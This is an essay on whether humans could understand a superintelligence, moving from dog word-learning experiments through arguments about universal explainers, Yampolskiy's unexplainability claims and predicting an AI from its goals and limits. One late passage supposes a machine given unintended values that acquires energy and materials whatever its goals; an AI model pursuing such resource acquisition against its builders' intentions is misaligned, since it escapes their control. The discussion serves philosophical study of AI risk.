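Experiments can partly show how much a dog misses. The best evidence that dogs understand more than sceptics expect comes from Chaser, a border collie. Pilley and Reid (2010), in *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, describe how trainers taught her one or two names a day, working four or five hours a day for three years, until she knew 1,022 toys by name. To rule out unintended hints, they put 20 toys in another room, out of the trainer's sight, and asked Chaser to fetch them one at a time. She fetched at least 18 of the 20 correctly in each of 145 such tests. The trainers stopped because they could no longer spare the time, and they had seen no sign that she was learning more slowly.

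A dog could pass this test without understanding that words name things. The psychologist Paul Bloom had raised this doubt about an earlier border collie, Rico, who might have heard "sock" as an order to fetch the sock. Pilley and Reid therefore combined three toys with three commands: pick the toy up, touch it with a paw, or touch it with the nose. Chaser had never heard any of these commands with any of these toys. In 14 random combinations she did the right thing to the right toy every time, although a guess would be right only one time in nine. Three people who scored the video first watched it with the sound off, so they could not know what the experimenter had asked for.

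Chaser also learned the category words "ball", "Frisbee" and "toy". "Toy" is the most interesting, because her toys looked much like the household objects that were not toys, and differed mainly in that she could play with them. In eight trials out of eight, she also worked out that an unfamiliar name belonged to the only unfamiliar object in a group. She remembered five of the eight new names after ten minutes, but only one after a day.

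Few dogs can do anything like this. In *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2023) searched for five years and confirmed 41 dogs that knew the names of 5 to 86 toys, 29 on average. About three-quarters of the owners who completed a questionnaire had not set out to teach the names, and their dogs had learned them through play. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* notes that dogs selected at random do not learn object names even after months of intensive training. In one four-month attempt, the dogs learned commands for actions but not names for objects.

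Even a gifted dog may generalize words differently than we do. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* notes that Chaser, a border collie, knew as many words as a very young child, and then tests how another border collie, Gable, applied new names to new objects. Children tend to extend an object's name to things of the same shape, but Gable extended names to things of the same size and, after longer practice, to things of the same texture.

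Following *Hamlet* takes much more than knowing names. The ghost says that Claudius poured poison in his ear, and Hamlet wonders whether the ghost is telling the truth. To understand this, a listener has to nest the poisoning inside the ghost's report, and the report inside Hamlet's doubt. Rácz, Boros and Andics (2025), in *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills*, count this kind of nesting, along with the use of symbols, among the abilities that theorists most often consider essential to language. They find only weak evidence that other animals have either ability. They also note that nobody has systematically studied how well dogs can combine concepts, so the exact limits of a dog's understanding are unknown.

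### The analogy as an inference

The argument from the dog to humans can be set out like this:

1. A dog cannot grasp *Hamlet*, however anyone teaches it, and cannot know what it is missing.
2. The reason is that human intelligence far exceeds a dog's.
3. The intelligence of a superintelligence would exceed ours at least as far.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would have ideas that humans could not grasp, however anyone taught them, and humans could not know what they were missing.

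The experiments leave little doubt about premise 1. Premise 3 goes beyond the definition of superintelligence, which requires performance much better than ours but not a gap as wide as the one between people and dogs. Most objections concern premise 2. If something other than a difference in intelligence keeps the dog from understanding the play, and humans lack that handicap, the conclusion does not follow.

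The conclusion also covers only some of a superintelligence's ideas, not everything about it. A dog cannot understand *Hamlet*, but it can tell when its owner is about to go out, and the programmer Hal Finney argued in the 1998 debate that even insects get some things right about humans. The claim that we could not know what we were missing is weaker still, because people, unlike dogs, can at least suspect that they are missing something, as anyone worried by the argument already does.

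### Whether minds form a ladder

Hanson objected in 1998 that the analogy relies on ranking all creatures on one scale of intelligence and assuming that none can understand another much higher up. He thought this ignored what the sciences of mind have learned about the many sides of intelligence. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, asks how anyone could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. He says a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. Biologists have firmer evidence for Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird that buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later from memory. Few people could do the same, but nobody concludes that the nutcracker has thoughts we could never understand.

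*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a more formal reason for doubting the scale. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn this into a single number, somebody has to decide how much each goal and environment counts, and many choices are equally reasonable. Suppose one mind scores 9 for language and 6 for memory, and another scores the reverse. Which is more intelligent depends on whether language or memory counts for more.

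This does not help much against a superintelligence as people usually define it. A mind that scored 20 for both would rank above the other two under any weighting of the scores. An intellect that exceeds humans in virtually all domains would therefore rank above us on almost any reasonable scale, even if no scale is the correct one. Kelly answers that no single machine will ever do everything better than people. That is a prediction about what engineers will build, and if he is wrong, the ladder objection is much weaker.

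Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at or near the maximum level of intelligence. That would be a surprising coincidence, because the human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on roughly 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a computer in a data centre. Bostrom has suggested that humans may be close to the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as any species could.

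A mind could also be closed to us because it differs from ours, without being better. Kelly expects machines to develop ways of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, and calls the results "extra-human" to avoid implying that they stand above us. If he is right about how alien such minds will be, rejecting the idea that they rank above us makes it no easier to believe that we would understand them.

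### Missing language or lower rank

The dog may fail to follow *Hamlet* simply because it has no language and has never lived a human life. A person who knows no English would also miss most of a performance, and even people from different societies understand the play differently. The anthropologist Laura Bohannan told the story to elders of the Tiv people in West Africa and described the result in *Shakespeare in the Bush* (1966). They thought Claudius had done well to marry his brother's widow quickly, and they did not believe in ghosts, so they took the dead king for an omen sent by a witch. They found the story interesting and offered to teach her what it really meant. Some of an audience's difficulty with a play comes from differences in custom, which people can explain to one another. Hanson and Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, argued that general language and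 reasoning set humans apart from other animals. If they are right, we would not have the dog's handicap in trying to understand a superintelligence.

Upbringing does not explain why dogs lack language. *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* observes that pet dogs and infants grow up in much the same setting, with a family that talks around them every day. Only the infants learn to speak. Upbringing does make some difference for other species. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* analyses how Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols, responded to pairs of commands that used the same words in a different order. Pouring the Coke in the lemonade is a different task from pouring the lemonade in the Coke, so knowing the separate words is not enough. Kanzi did better than chance, which suggests that one ape had learned a rule of English word order. His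 case suggests that language may be a matter of degree, rather than something an animal either has or lacks.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed a comparison that does not depend on language. People with a permanent mental age of nine speak and live among others, but they will never understand general relativity. Nagel asked us to imagine a world in which everyone was like this. Relativity would still be true there, although nobody could grasp it, and he saw no reason why our own position should be different. This is a better analogy than the dog, but it does not show whether the truths beyond ordinary adults' understanding are few or many.

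### Minds with tools

The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry accept that evolution left the human brain with limits, but argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn confuses two meanings of understanding. People may be unable to grasp something intuitively and still represent it accurately. Nobody can picture four-dimensional spacetime, yet physicists describe it in equations and use them to correct the clocks on navigation satellites. In later work with the physicist Taner Edis, they distinguish the limits of an unaided brain from those of one aided by writing, mathematics, instruments and colleagues. These aids can be combined in endless ways, so anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery would have to show that no combination could bring us closer to an answer.

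The dog has few such aids, which makes it a poor guide to what humans can achieve with theirs. Some owners have tried to provide one, a soundboard with buttons that play recorded words when the dog presses them. They report that their dogs use the buttons to ask for things, form sentences and describe dreams. Lenkei, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!* and conclude that it remains questionable whether spoken language in dogs is feasible. One research group, which worked with the largest maker of the boards, published results suggesting that dogs may press the buttons deliberately. Other researchers warn that the recordings are so distorted that dogs may not hear them as words.

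A defender of closure can argue from the soundboard that a tool helps only a mind that can use it, just as a library does nothing for a dog. Humans may likewise be unable to invent or use the tool they would need to grasp some idea. Vlerick and Boudry can answer that people, unlike dogs, keep inventing tools that let them invent others, and that nobody has shown where this must stop. They have the better case about science, because its history contains many ideas that no unaided person could have reached.

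Vlerick and Boudry's distinction is less reassuring for art. People who could write down a superintelligence's ideas and calculate with them might still not grasp them the way an audience grasps *Hamlet*. They would call such ideas psychologically closed to us, even though we could represent them. This may not matter much for a theory of physics, but following a play takes more than storing its text correctly.

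### Genius that nobody could recognise

David Manheim, who studies the risks of AI, has asked whether the idea of creative work beyond the reach of human minds is coherent. He imagines a superintelligent composer whose music sounds like static to us but is full of brilliant structure. Humans might be unable to tell whether it was genius or gibberish, and he is unsure whether genius of that kind exists. He contrasts this with chess, where programs far stronger than any person are still playing chess and people can follow most of what they do.

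The example of the dog at the theatre answers part of his question. *Hamlet* is a work of genius that no dog can understand, so the idea of a work of genius that an entire kind of mind can't understand is coherent. It would be odd if that idea became incoherent when the minds in question were human.

It is harder to say how we could recognise one. Another writer suggested to Manheim that people could look for hidden structure by checking whether other programs can predict or compress the static. If they can, the static contains a pattern that no listener hears, but failure wouldn't rule one out. For example, the digits of pi from the billionth place onward look random and an ordinary compression program can't compress them, but a short program can generate them all.

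Structure also doesn't guarantee quality, since a telephone directory is highly structured. Much of *Hamlet*'s greatness lies in its effect on the people who watch it, and static that moved no human listener could be great only for other kinds of listeners. Manheim makes a related point that if a superintelligence designed a city so strange that its residents could make no sense of it, it would have failed to design a good city. Something made for people to live in or enjoy has to be partly intelligible to them.

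Many tasks are not like that. Manheim came to think that the music was a poor example, and that it mattered more whether important fields contain problems whose solutions a superintelligence could understand but humans could not. One of his candidates is a treatment that reverses ageing. Knowing that it was safe without decades of trials would require predicting its effects on a very complicated body many years ahead. A patient could benefit from the treatment even if no doctor could follow the reasoning behind it.

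## The view that humans can understand anything that can be explained

Some writers defend the universality claim, which holds that human minds, given time and external memory such as paper, can understand anything that has an explanation. On this view, a doctor who could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning behind an anti-ageing treatment might lack only the time to work through it. People might still be unable to predict what a superintelligence would do, or to know what it is like to be one. But they would not be like the dog at the theatre, because humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there is no higher one.

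### Universal machines

The idea of universality comes from the theory of computation. In the 1936 paper that contains his proof about the halting problem, Turing asked what a person does when calculating by rule with pencil and paper. He reduced the work to a simple machine with a paper tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or nothing. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state.

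A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only two rules. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it finds a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or an empty square, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, it turns the last two digits into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

That machine can do nothing else, but Turing showed that a single universal machine can do the work of all the others. Somebody writes the adding machine's table on the tape as a string of symbols, followed by the number 1011. The universal machine looks up the rule that applies, makes the change, and goes back to the table for the next rule. With a different table on the tape, it would multiply or play chess. A universal machine can be simple. The one that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described in 1962 has seven states and four symbols, so its own table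 has at most 28 entries.

An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite and it will eventually break. Nobody has found a computer that can compute anything a universal Turing machine cannot. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, told the podcaster Joseph Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that even quantum computers, which are much faster at some tasks, compute the same range of functions. Anybody can learn 28 rules and apply them with a pencil and an eraser, so if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of its thinking.

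### From universal machines to universal minds

Damien Sullivan built on this result in the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity. He was answering Yudkowsky, who then believed that superhuman minds could work out why anything exists. Sullivan imagined a newborn superintelligence to which every theorem people have proved was as obvious as counting. It would start where our knowledge ends and advance much faster than we do, but he thought an open-minded person with enough time could still follow it. Because people can act as universal machines, he compared the gap to the one between a Pentium processor and Intel's 8086, released fifteen years earlier. He thought a difference in kind would be more like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe that anything is that far above us.

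Sullivan also doubted that ideas are deeper when a mind has them built in. A dog probably has an inborn sense of small numbers but cannot go beyond it. A superintelligence might have an inborn sense of infinite numbers, but mathematicians have reasoned about those since Georg Cantor's work in the 1870s. Sullivan allowed that some ideas might have more parts than our memory can hold, made an exception for the question of why anything exists, and admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

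In the same debate, Hanson started from the sharp distinction that theories of language, logic and computation draw between restricted systems and general ones. Traffic lights can convey only a few messages, whereas English can describe traffic lights, tax law and English grammar. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, so their failure is weak evidence about whether one mind capable of abstract thought can understand another. In his view, how well one such mind understands another depends mostly on how much it knows about minds in general. He accepted that understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts nobody has thought of yet. But he saw little reason why we could not invent or learn them, since people had already learned a great deal about quantum computers in a few years of serious study.

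Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) contains the most ambitious version of the claim. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the central passage. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains are only too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of speed or memory would be enough, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

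He compares such a claim to the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Persephone must spend part of each year in the underworld. The storyteller could replace her with any other god and explain winter equally well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is much harder to alter. It implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter, which anyone can check. A realm that only superhumans can explain would be like the myth, because people could say anything they liked about it.

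This is a good reason for scientists not to use such a realm in their theories, but it doesn't show that no such realm exists. Rees said only that we might be unable to grasp the explanations of the truths beyond us, as Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine could not grasp relativity. He did not say that those truths have no explanation. Deutsch can reply that anyone who calls a thing impossible should explain why. Turing did so for the halting problem, but nobody has done so for the limits of human thought. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that his view is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong.

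In the same interview Deutsch divides his case into hardware and software. He argues that the brain is a universal computer, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people could extend both with whatever technology the superintelligence uses. If an alien brain had a special part for some kind of insight, that part would work by passing signals to the rest of the brain, and an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to ours. As for software, he thinks humans already run a program that can create any explanation, which makes us "universal explainers". He expects any true artificial general intelligence to be one too, and therefore a person.

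Turing's theorem supports only the first half. A universal computer can run any program, but somebody has to write and install the program, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that humans can do that for every possible idea. In the book, Deutsch grants that there might be several levels of universality, but he says he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes that there is only one.

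One of his own examples shows why that assumption matters. Roman numerals require new symbols as numbers grow, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position can represent every whole number. This is a jump to universality, but only for whole numbers. No whole number equals a half, and no finite string of decimal digits exactly equals the square root of two. People who knew only whole numbers might well believe that their notation could express every number.

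### Following the steps without understanding them

A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a thought experiment in which he is locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the symbols the book prescribes, and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he understands no Chinese. Searle was arguing against the idea that a computer understands whatever it has the right program for, but his example is also a problem for Sullivan. A person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might likewise produce its answers without understanding them.

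Some philosophers reply that the whole system, consisting of the man, the book and the paper, understands Chinese. This is a serious answer to Searle, but it doesn't support the universality claim, because the whole system could understand the superintelligence's idea without the person inside understanding it.

One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrates the difference between following steps and understanding them. He says he could not explain to his kindergarten self what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols of simple logic, and so could have performed each operation. But he would not have known why he was doing it or how it related to anything else, and he could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

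Another participant mentions the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and produces a third. Its definition has three lines:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)

A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The last two lines apply when the numbers they refer to are greater than zero. A(3, 3) is only 61, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and nobody could write out A(5, 5) in full. Somebody with endless paper could in principle compute it and learn very little from the result. But the example also supports the universalists, because mathematicians understand the function well and can prove how fast it grows after computing only a few of its values. Understanding does not require working through every step, so humans may be able to understand a computation that is too long for them to carry out.

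Deutsch's defenders in the discussion answer that he never equated computing with understanding. If he had, he would not have needed a separate idea of universal explainers. They are right, and Searle's Chinese room is no objection to Deutsch's version. But on this defence, Deutsch can no longer rely on a mathematical proof that humans are universal. Sullivan's proof shows only that people could carry out the steps of a computation.

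### When a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind

The condition "given time" can require far more time than a person has. Suppose that a superintelligence reaches a conclusion in a trillion operations. A person repeating them by hand at one per second, without stopping, would take about 31,700 years. A trillion operations is not many for a language model. One with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it produces, so a trillion operations would produce only about five of them.

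Adding people helps only if the work can be divided. A million clerks could finish a perfectly divisible task of this size in under twelve days. But with a rule such as the logistic equation, each step needs the result of the one before, so most of the clerks would sit idle.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion concludes that a quantitative limit on human minds is also a qualitative one. A true universal Turing machine has unlimited memory, which no human has. A mind with limited memory can only consider theories up to a certain size, and any larger theory is impossible for it to grasp. A defender answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The critic could respond that paper increases how much a person can store but not how much they can think about at once.

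Deutsch accepts part of this. He told Patel that some instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But the same is true of other finite minds. With 20 cities there are about 61 million billion possible routes. A machine a million times faster than ours that checked them one at a time could handle only four more cities in the same time. Programs with cleverer methods have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of points, and a superintelligence might have better methods still, but one mind can explain a method to another.

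### Shorter explanations and shared ones

The best reply to the problem of time is that an explanation can be far shorter than the computation it replaces. If two opposite corners are sawn off a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot exactly cover the 62 squares left. A computer could establish this by trying every arrangement, but the search would be very long. A person can see why in a few seconds. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

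People also compress what they hold in mind. Yampolskiy, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts a machine that can keep a trillion items in short-term memory with a person, who can keep about seven. The human limit is less severe than it sounds, because an item can be almost any size. A biologist holds the fourteen letters of "photosynthesis", along with what she has learned about it over years of study, as one item. Mathematicians do the same when they name a long construction and then reason with the name.

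But Yampolskiy bases an argument on the limits of compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N zeros and ones, and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. Yampolskiy treats an explanation of a decision as a compressed copy of the system that made it, and infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and simple enough to understand.

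His example is a neural network that approves or refuses loans based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be useless to the applicant. A short explanation might mention the two most important facts, but the other 98 also counted and might have changed the result.

The counting argument proves less than this example suggests. Nearly all strings are incompressible because nearly all strings are random, but a network that makes good decisions has learned regularities in the world, and regularities make compression possible. A good explanation also does more than compress. In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch observes that Napoleon might have won at Waterloo if one atom had moved differently years earlier, but the atom would not explain the battle. Numbers of soldiers, guns and tactics explain it, although they leave out almost everything that happened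 there. Still, Yampolskiy is right about decisions that depend on many small factors of similar size, because no shorter account can replace the full list. He points out that an AI limited to decisions it could explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

When an explanation is too long for any one person to follow, a group can divide it. Hanson argued that individuals may have limits on the complexity they can handle but that humanity as a whole does not. One test case is the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic components of every finite system of symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills more than ten thousand pages across several hundred papers. Experts can explain the theorem and the strategy of the proof, but very few people, if any, have checked every page.

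The history of this proof gives both sides some support. Its leading organiser announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part was unfinished, and two mathematicians needed more than 1,200 pages to fill the gap in 2004. When understanding is spread over so many people, an error can survive for a long time because everyone assumes that someone else has dealt with it. But specialists found and repaired this gap, and others have been writing a shorter proof. People can share understanding in this way if each part is small enough for someone to understand and at least a few people understand how the parts fit together. Universalists have to assume that a superintelligence's ideas would always divide like this.

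### Where universality begins

People differ a good deal in what they manage to understand, which complicates a claim about all human minds. In another exchange on LessWrong, a writer argued that humans are universal learners, and a critic asked whether that was true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. If there is a boundary, somebody should be able to say roughly where it lies and why ten more points make someone a universal learner there but only save time everywhere else. If there is no boundary, then either everyone is a universal learner, which the critic found hard to believe, or universality comes in degrees, in which case a superintelligence could have more of it than we do.

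Patel pressed Deutsch on the same point with a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. He described them as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. He attributed their difficulties to software, meaning what a person has already learned and wants to learn. He gave the example of some of his relatives, who had to emigrate and so learned languages they had never expected to speak.

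The survey is weaker evidence than Patel supposed. According to its 1993 report, many people at the lowest level could do simple tasks of this kind, and a quarter of that group were immigrants who may still have been learning English. His other evidence, that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, is harder to dismiss. He put the correlation at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat both twins alike because of some trait that nobody has measured. As Patel replied, researchers would have to have missed a trait plain enough for parents in different families to respond to it.

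In Walker's dialogue, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends the research on heredity but notes that it measures differences within a population. It can't show how a particular person came to have a particular idea, or which ideas that person could never have. So the evidence from twins counts against Deutsch's view that people differ mainly in what they have learned and want, but it doesn't refute universality. Some people may need much longer than others to understand the same idea. However, a person who would need four hundred years to learn quantum theory would, in practice, never learn it.

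Computation has sharp boundaries, so the demand for a boundary is less of a problem than it looks. One example is a machine with a fixed set of rules and some counters, each holding a whole number that the machine can raise or lower by one and compare with zero. With one counter, the machine is not universal, but Minsky proved that with two it is, provided the input is suitably encoded. A third counter makes the machine faster but adds nothing to what it can compute. A small addition can therefore make a machine universal, after which further additions don't extend what it can compute. But nobody has found anything in the brain that corresponds to the second counter, so universalists can say only that such a threshold is possible.

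Differences between people also suggest what learning from a superintelligence might be like. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that one mark of a superintelligence would be exceeding John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Universities now teach von Neumann's theorem about games between two opponents, which he proved in 1928, to undergraduates who could never have discovered it. Understanding an idea usually takes less ability than finding it. But many people couldn't follow the course however long it lasted, and we can't tell from the comparison how many of us would be in their position with a superintelligence.

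Yampolskiy also relies on differences in intelligence. He expects that people could not understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ compares people with one another and does not measure the difficulty of ideas. On the usual scale, about one person in 10²³ would score 250. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so no test could establish what such a person can understand. His comparison with children works better. Parents who tell a five-year-old that a stork brings babies do so partly because the true account is too complicated. The child can learn about DNA ten years later, but an adult who got a similarly simplified account from a superintelligence could not expect to mature enough to understand the true one.

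### Explanations as proofs

Yampolskiy's most formal argument, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the idea that a perfect explanation would prove that a decision was correct. A chess program that sacrifices its queen can explain the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. Yampolskiy then pairs each decision of an AI with a mathematical conjecture about whole numbers, and each explanation with a proof of that conjecture. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions must be "fundamentally unexplainable/incomprehensible".

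The weak step is pairing decisions with mathematical conjectures. Yampolskiy notes that the pairing need not preserve the meaning of the decision, and without that, the conclusion does not follow. For example, anybody can number a bank's decisions and the conjectures of arithmetic so that the refusal of a loan and an unprovable conjecture both get the number 17. The bank may still have refused the loan because the applicant had no income.

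A more natural pairing of decisions with statements would not repair the argument either. For a decision that a computer has already made, the obvious statement is that this program, given this input, produces this output. If that statement is true, a complete record of the program's steps proves it. The record may be far too long to read, but that is the problem of time and memory again, not a result of Gödel's theorem. The claim that the decision was the best one possible might be unprovable, but people can explain a decision without proving that it was the best, as when a chess player says that she moved her knight to protect a pawn.

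Gödel's limit also applies to any superintelligence that reasons from such axioms. It cannot prove a statement that is unprovable from them, and if it adopted stronger axioms, it could tell us what they were. The theorem therefore gives no example of an explanation that a superintelligence has and humans cannot understand. The universality claim covers only what has an explanation, so a truth without one would not be an exception.

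Deutsch rejects the comparison between explanations and proofs. In *Deutsch Files III*, the investor Naval Ravikant asked him whether proof is on a different level from the rest of our knowledge, and Deutsch said that it isn't. In his view, mathematicians guess and criticise like everyone else, and differ only in studying truths that could not have been otherwise. He also told Patel that we could understand a law of physics even if it contained a function that no program can compute. We couldn't make certain predictions, but we could still study the function's properties. In the Game of Life, for example, no program can work out for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet a child can understand the rules that determine the outcome.

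*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* also reports an argument from counting states. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, some possible minds have many more, and so, supposedly, no human could fully understand them. But the number of states matters only if each state needs its own explanation. A counter made of 300 on-off switches has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an engineer can explain it in a minute.

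### Whether enhancement concedes the point

When other replies fail, universalists can appeal to enhancement. Deutsch assumes throughout that people will be able to add memory and speed to their brains. The participant in the LessWrong discussion who could not have taught his kindergarten self about semiconductors accepts that he might come to understand anything if engineers extended his mind gradually. He adds that his enhanced self could not then explain it to him as he is now.

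How much this concedes depends on the kind of enhancement. Allowing for paper and computers concedes nothing, since nobody claimed that humans could understand a superintelligence without tools. Allowing for implants that make people think faster or remember more would concede more. Vinge made his claim only about humans with present-day brains, so if we needed such implants to grasp a superintelligence's ideas, he would have been right about everyone without them. Deutsch could still maintain that no concept is beyond human understanding in principle.

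This view would concede the most if people needed new ways of forming concepts to understand a superintelligence. Deutsch told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If the altered ape still counts as the same mind, then apes can understand quantum theory, and Rees's comparison with the chimpanzee no longer shows a difference between apes and humans. If it counts as a different mind, then so must a person whose brain has to be rebuilt before it can follow a superintelligence.

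## The view that a superintelligence would be understood in part

Many people who write about superintelligence believe that humans could understand one only in part. They expect its detailed plans, and perhaps some of its ideas, to be beyond us, but they also expect us to know important things about it, such as what it was aiming at and what it could never do. This view does not depend on whether human minds are universal, or on what counts as the same mind after enhancement. People already rely on partial knowledge of one another. For example, a patient may have no idea how a surgeon will deal with a torn artery but still be right to expect her to stop the bleeding.

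### What insects get right about people

In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney started from a discouraging comparison: a posthuman is to a person as a person is to an insect. Insects understand nothing about human society, so we would apparently understand nothing about posthumans. Finney replied that insects probably understand nothing at all, so the comparison works only if we look at what they have instead. Their instincts amount to a simple model of the world, which leads a butterfly to flowers and away from large animals. Some of the people who approach a butterfly want to catch it, so a model that treats people as a possible threat is correct but incomplete. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans with models no richer than this.

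Finney concluded that we might make some simple but correct inferences about how posthumans would behave without coming close to appreciating their thoughts. However, insects acquired their models of people through natural selection, over a vast number of generations in which mistakes were often fatal. These models also fail when people do something new. Lice had no instinct to avoid insecticides, and a butterfly's model of people does not include ploughing its meadow. Humans should do better because they can reason about dangers they have not yet met, but the insect example shows only that a crude model can be good enough while the stronger party keeps behaving as before.

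### Predicting from goals and from limits

Bostrom thought people could predict much more than this. He expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would explain some of their behaviour. He also expected a superintelligence to colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because more material and energy would help with almost any goal.

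His most ambitious idea, the "track hypothesis", starts from the values of the people who build the first superintelligence. The builders could influence its values, and it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to match them. Each value defines an end state that contains as much of that value as possible, and the world would move towards it as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. A short list of values the builders might plausibly hold would therefore give a short list of possible futures.

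Bostrom saw two gaps in such predictions. It might be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, for example, and people might be unable to imagine how such extreme pleasure would feel. He accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this second sense as we are to goldfish, but he did not think this would stop us from predicting much of what they did.

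A more serious problem is that the builders may, as Bostrom allowed, mistakenly give the machine values they did not intend. People could not then predict what the machine would do from knowing its builders. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI safety and related subjects, suggests that people could still infer some of its behaviour. Explorers who found a huge alien machine might not know its purpose, but they could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power. Many different goals require energy and materials, so people can expect a capable agent to acquire these without knowing its goals.

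The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, asked what "unknowable" was supposed to mean. He thought that predicting means considering some futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would defeat Bob Dole, but there was good reason to think it very likely. A superintelligence would make forecasts less reliable without making every future equally probable.

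People can also rule out some futures. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine ever will. People can even discover such limits without new physics. In 1982 physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics that had been available since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

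Nielsen expected computer science to supply further limits. One of his examples, Succinct Circuit Value, is the problem of computing the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of the circuit. Computer scientists have proved that no conventional program can solve every case efficiently, however clever its designer. Conjectured limits are less dependable. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a certain logic puzzle must take to solve. According to Aaronson (2026), though, the time the model's method needs still grows almost exponentially.

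Nielsen admitted that such constraints are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about politics or economics after a superintelligence arrives. We can know that a machine cannot send messages into the past and still know little about what it will do next week. Our beliefs about physical limits are also only as reliable as our physics, and a tenth-century scholar would have ruled out much of what engineers did in the twentieth century.

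### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Yudkowsky later gave the best-known argument that people can predict the results of a superior mind's actions without predicting the actions. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he considers a game between the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell them apart by their moves. He would predict either player's next move by looking for the best one he could find, so his prediction would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger is therefore a belief about who will win.

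His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. At each junction he cannot tell which way the friend will turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the roads. He does not even need to know where in the city the journey began, whereas an astronomer predicting the position of Mars has to calculate forwards from where the planets are now.

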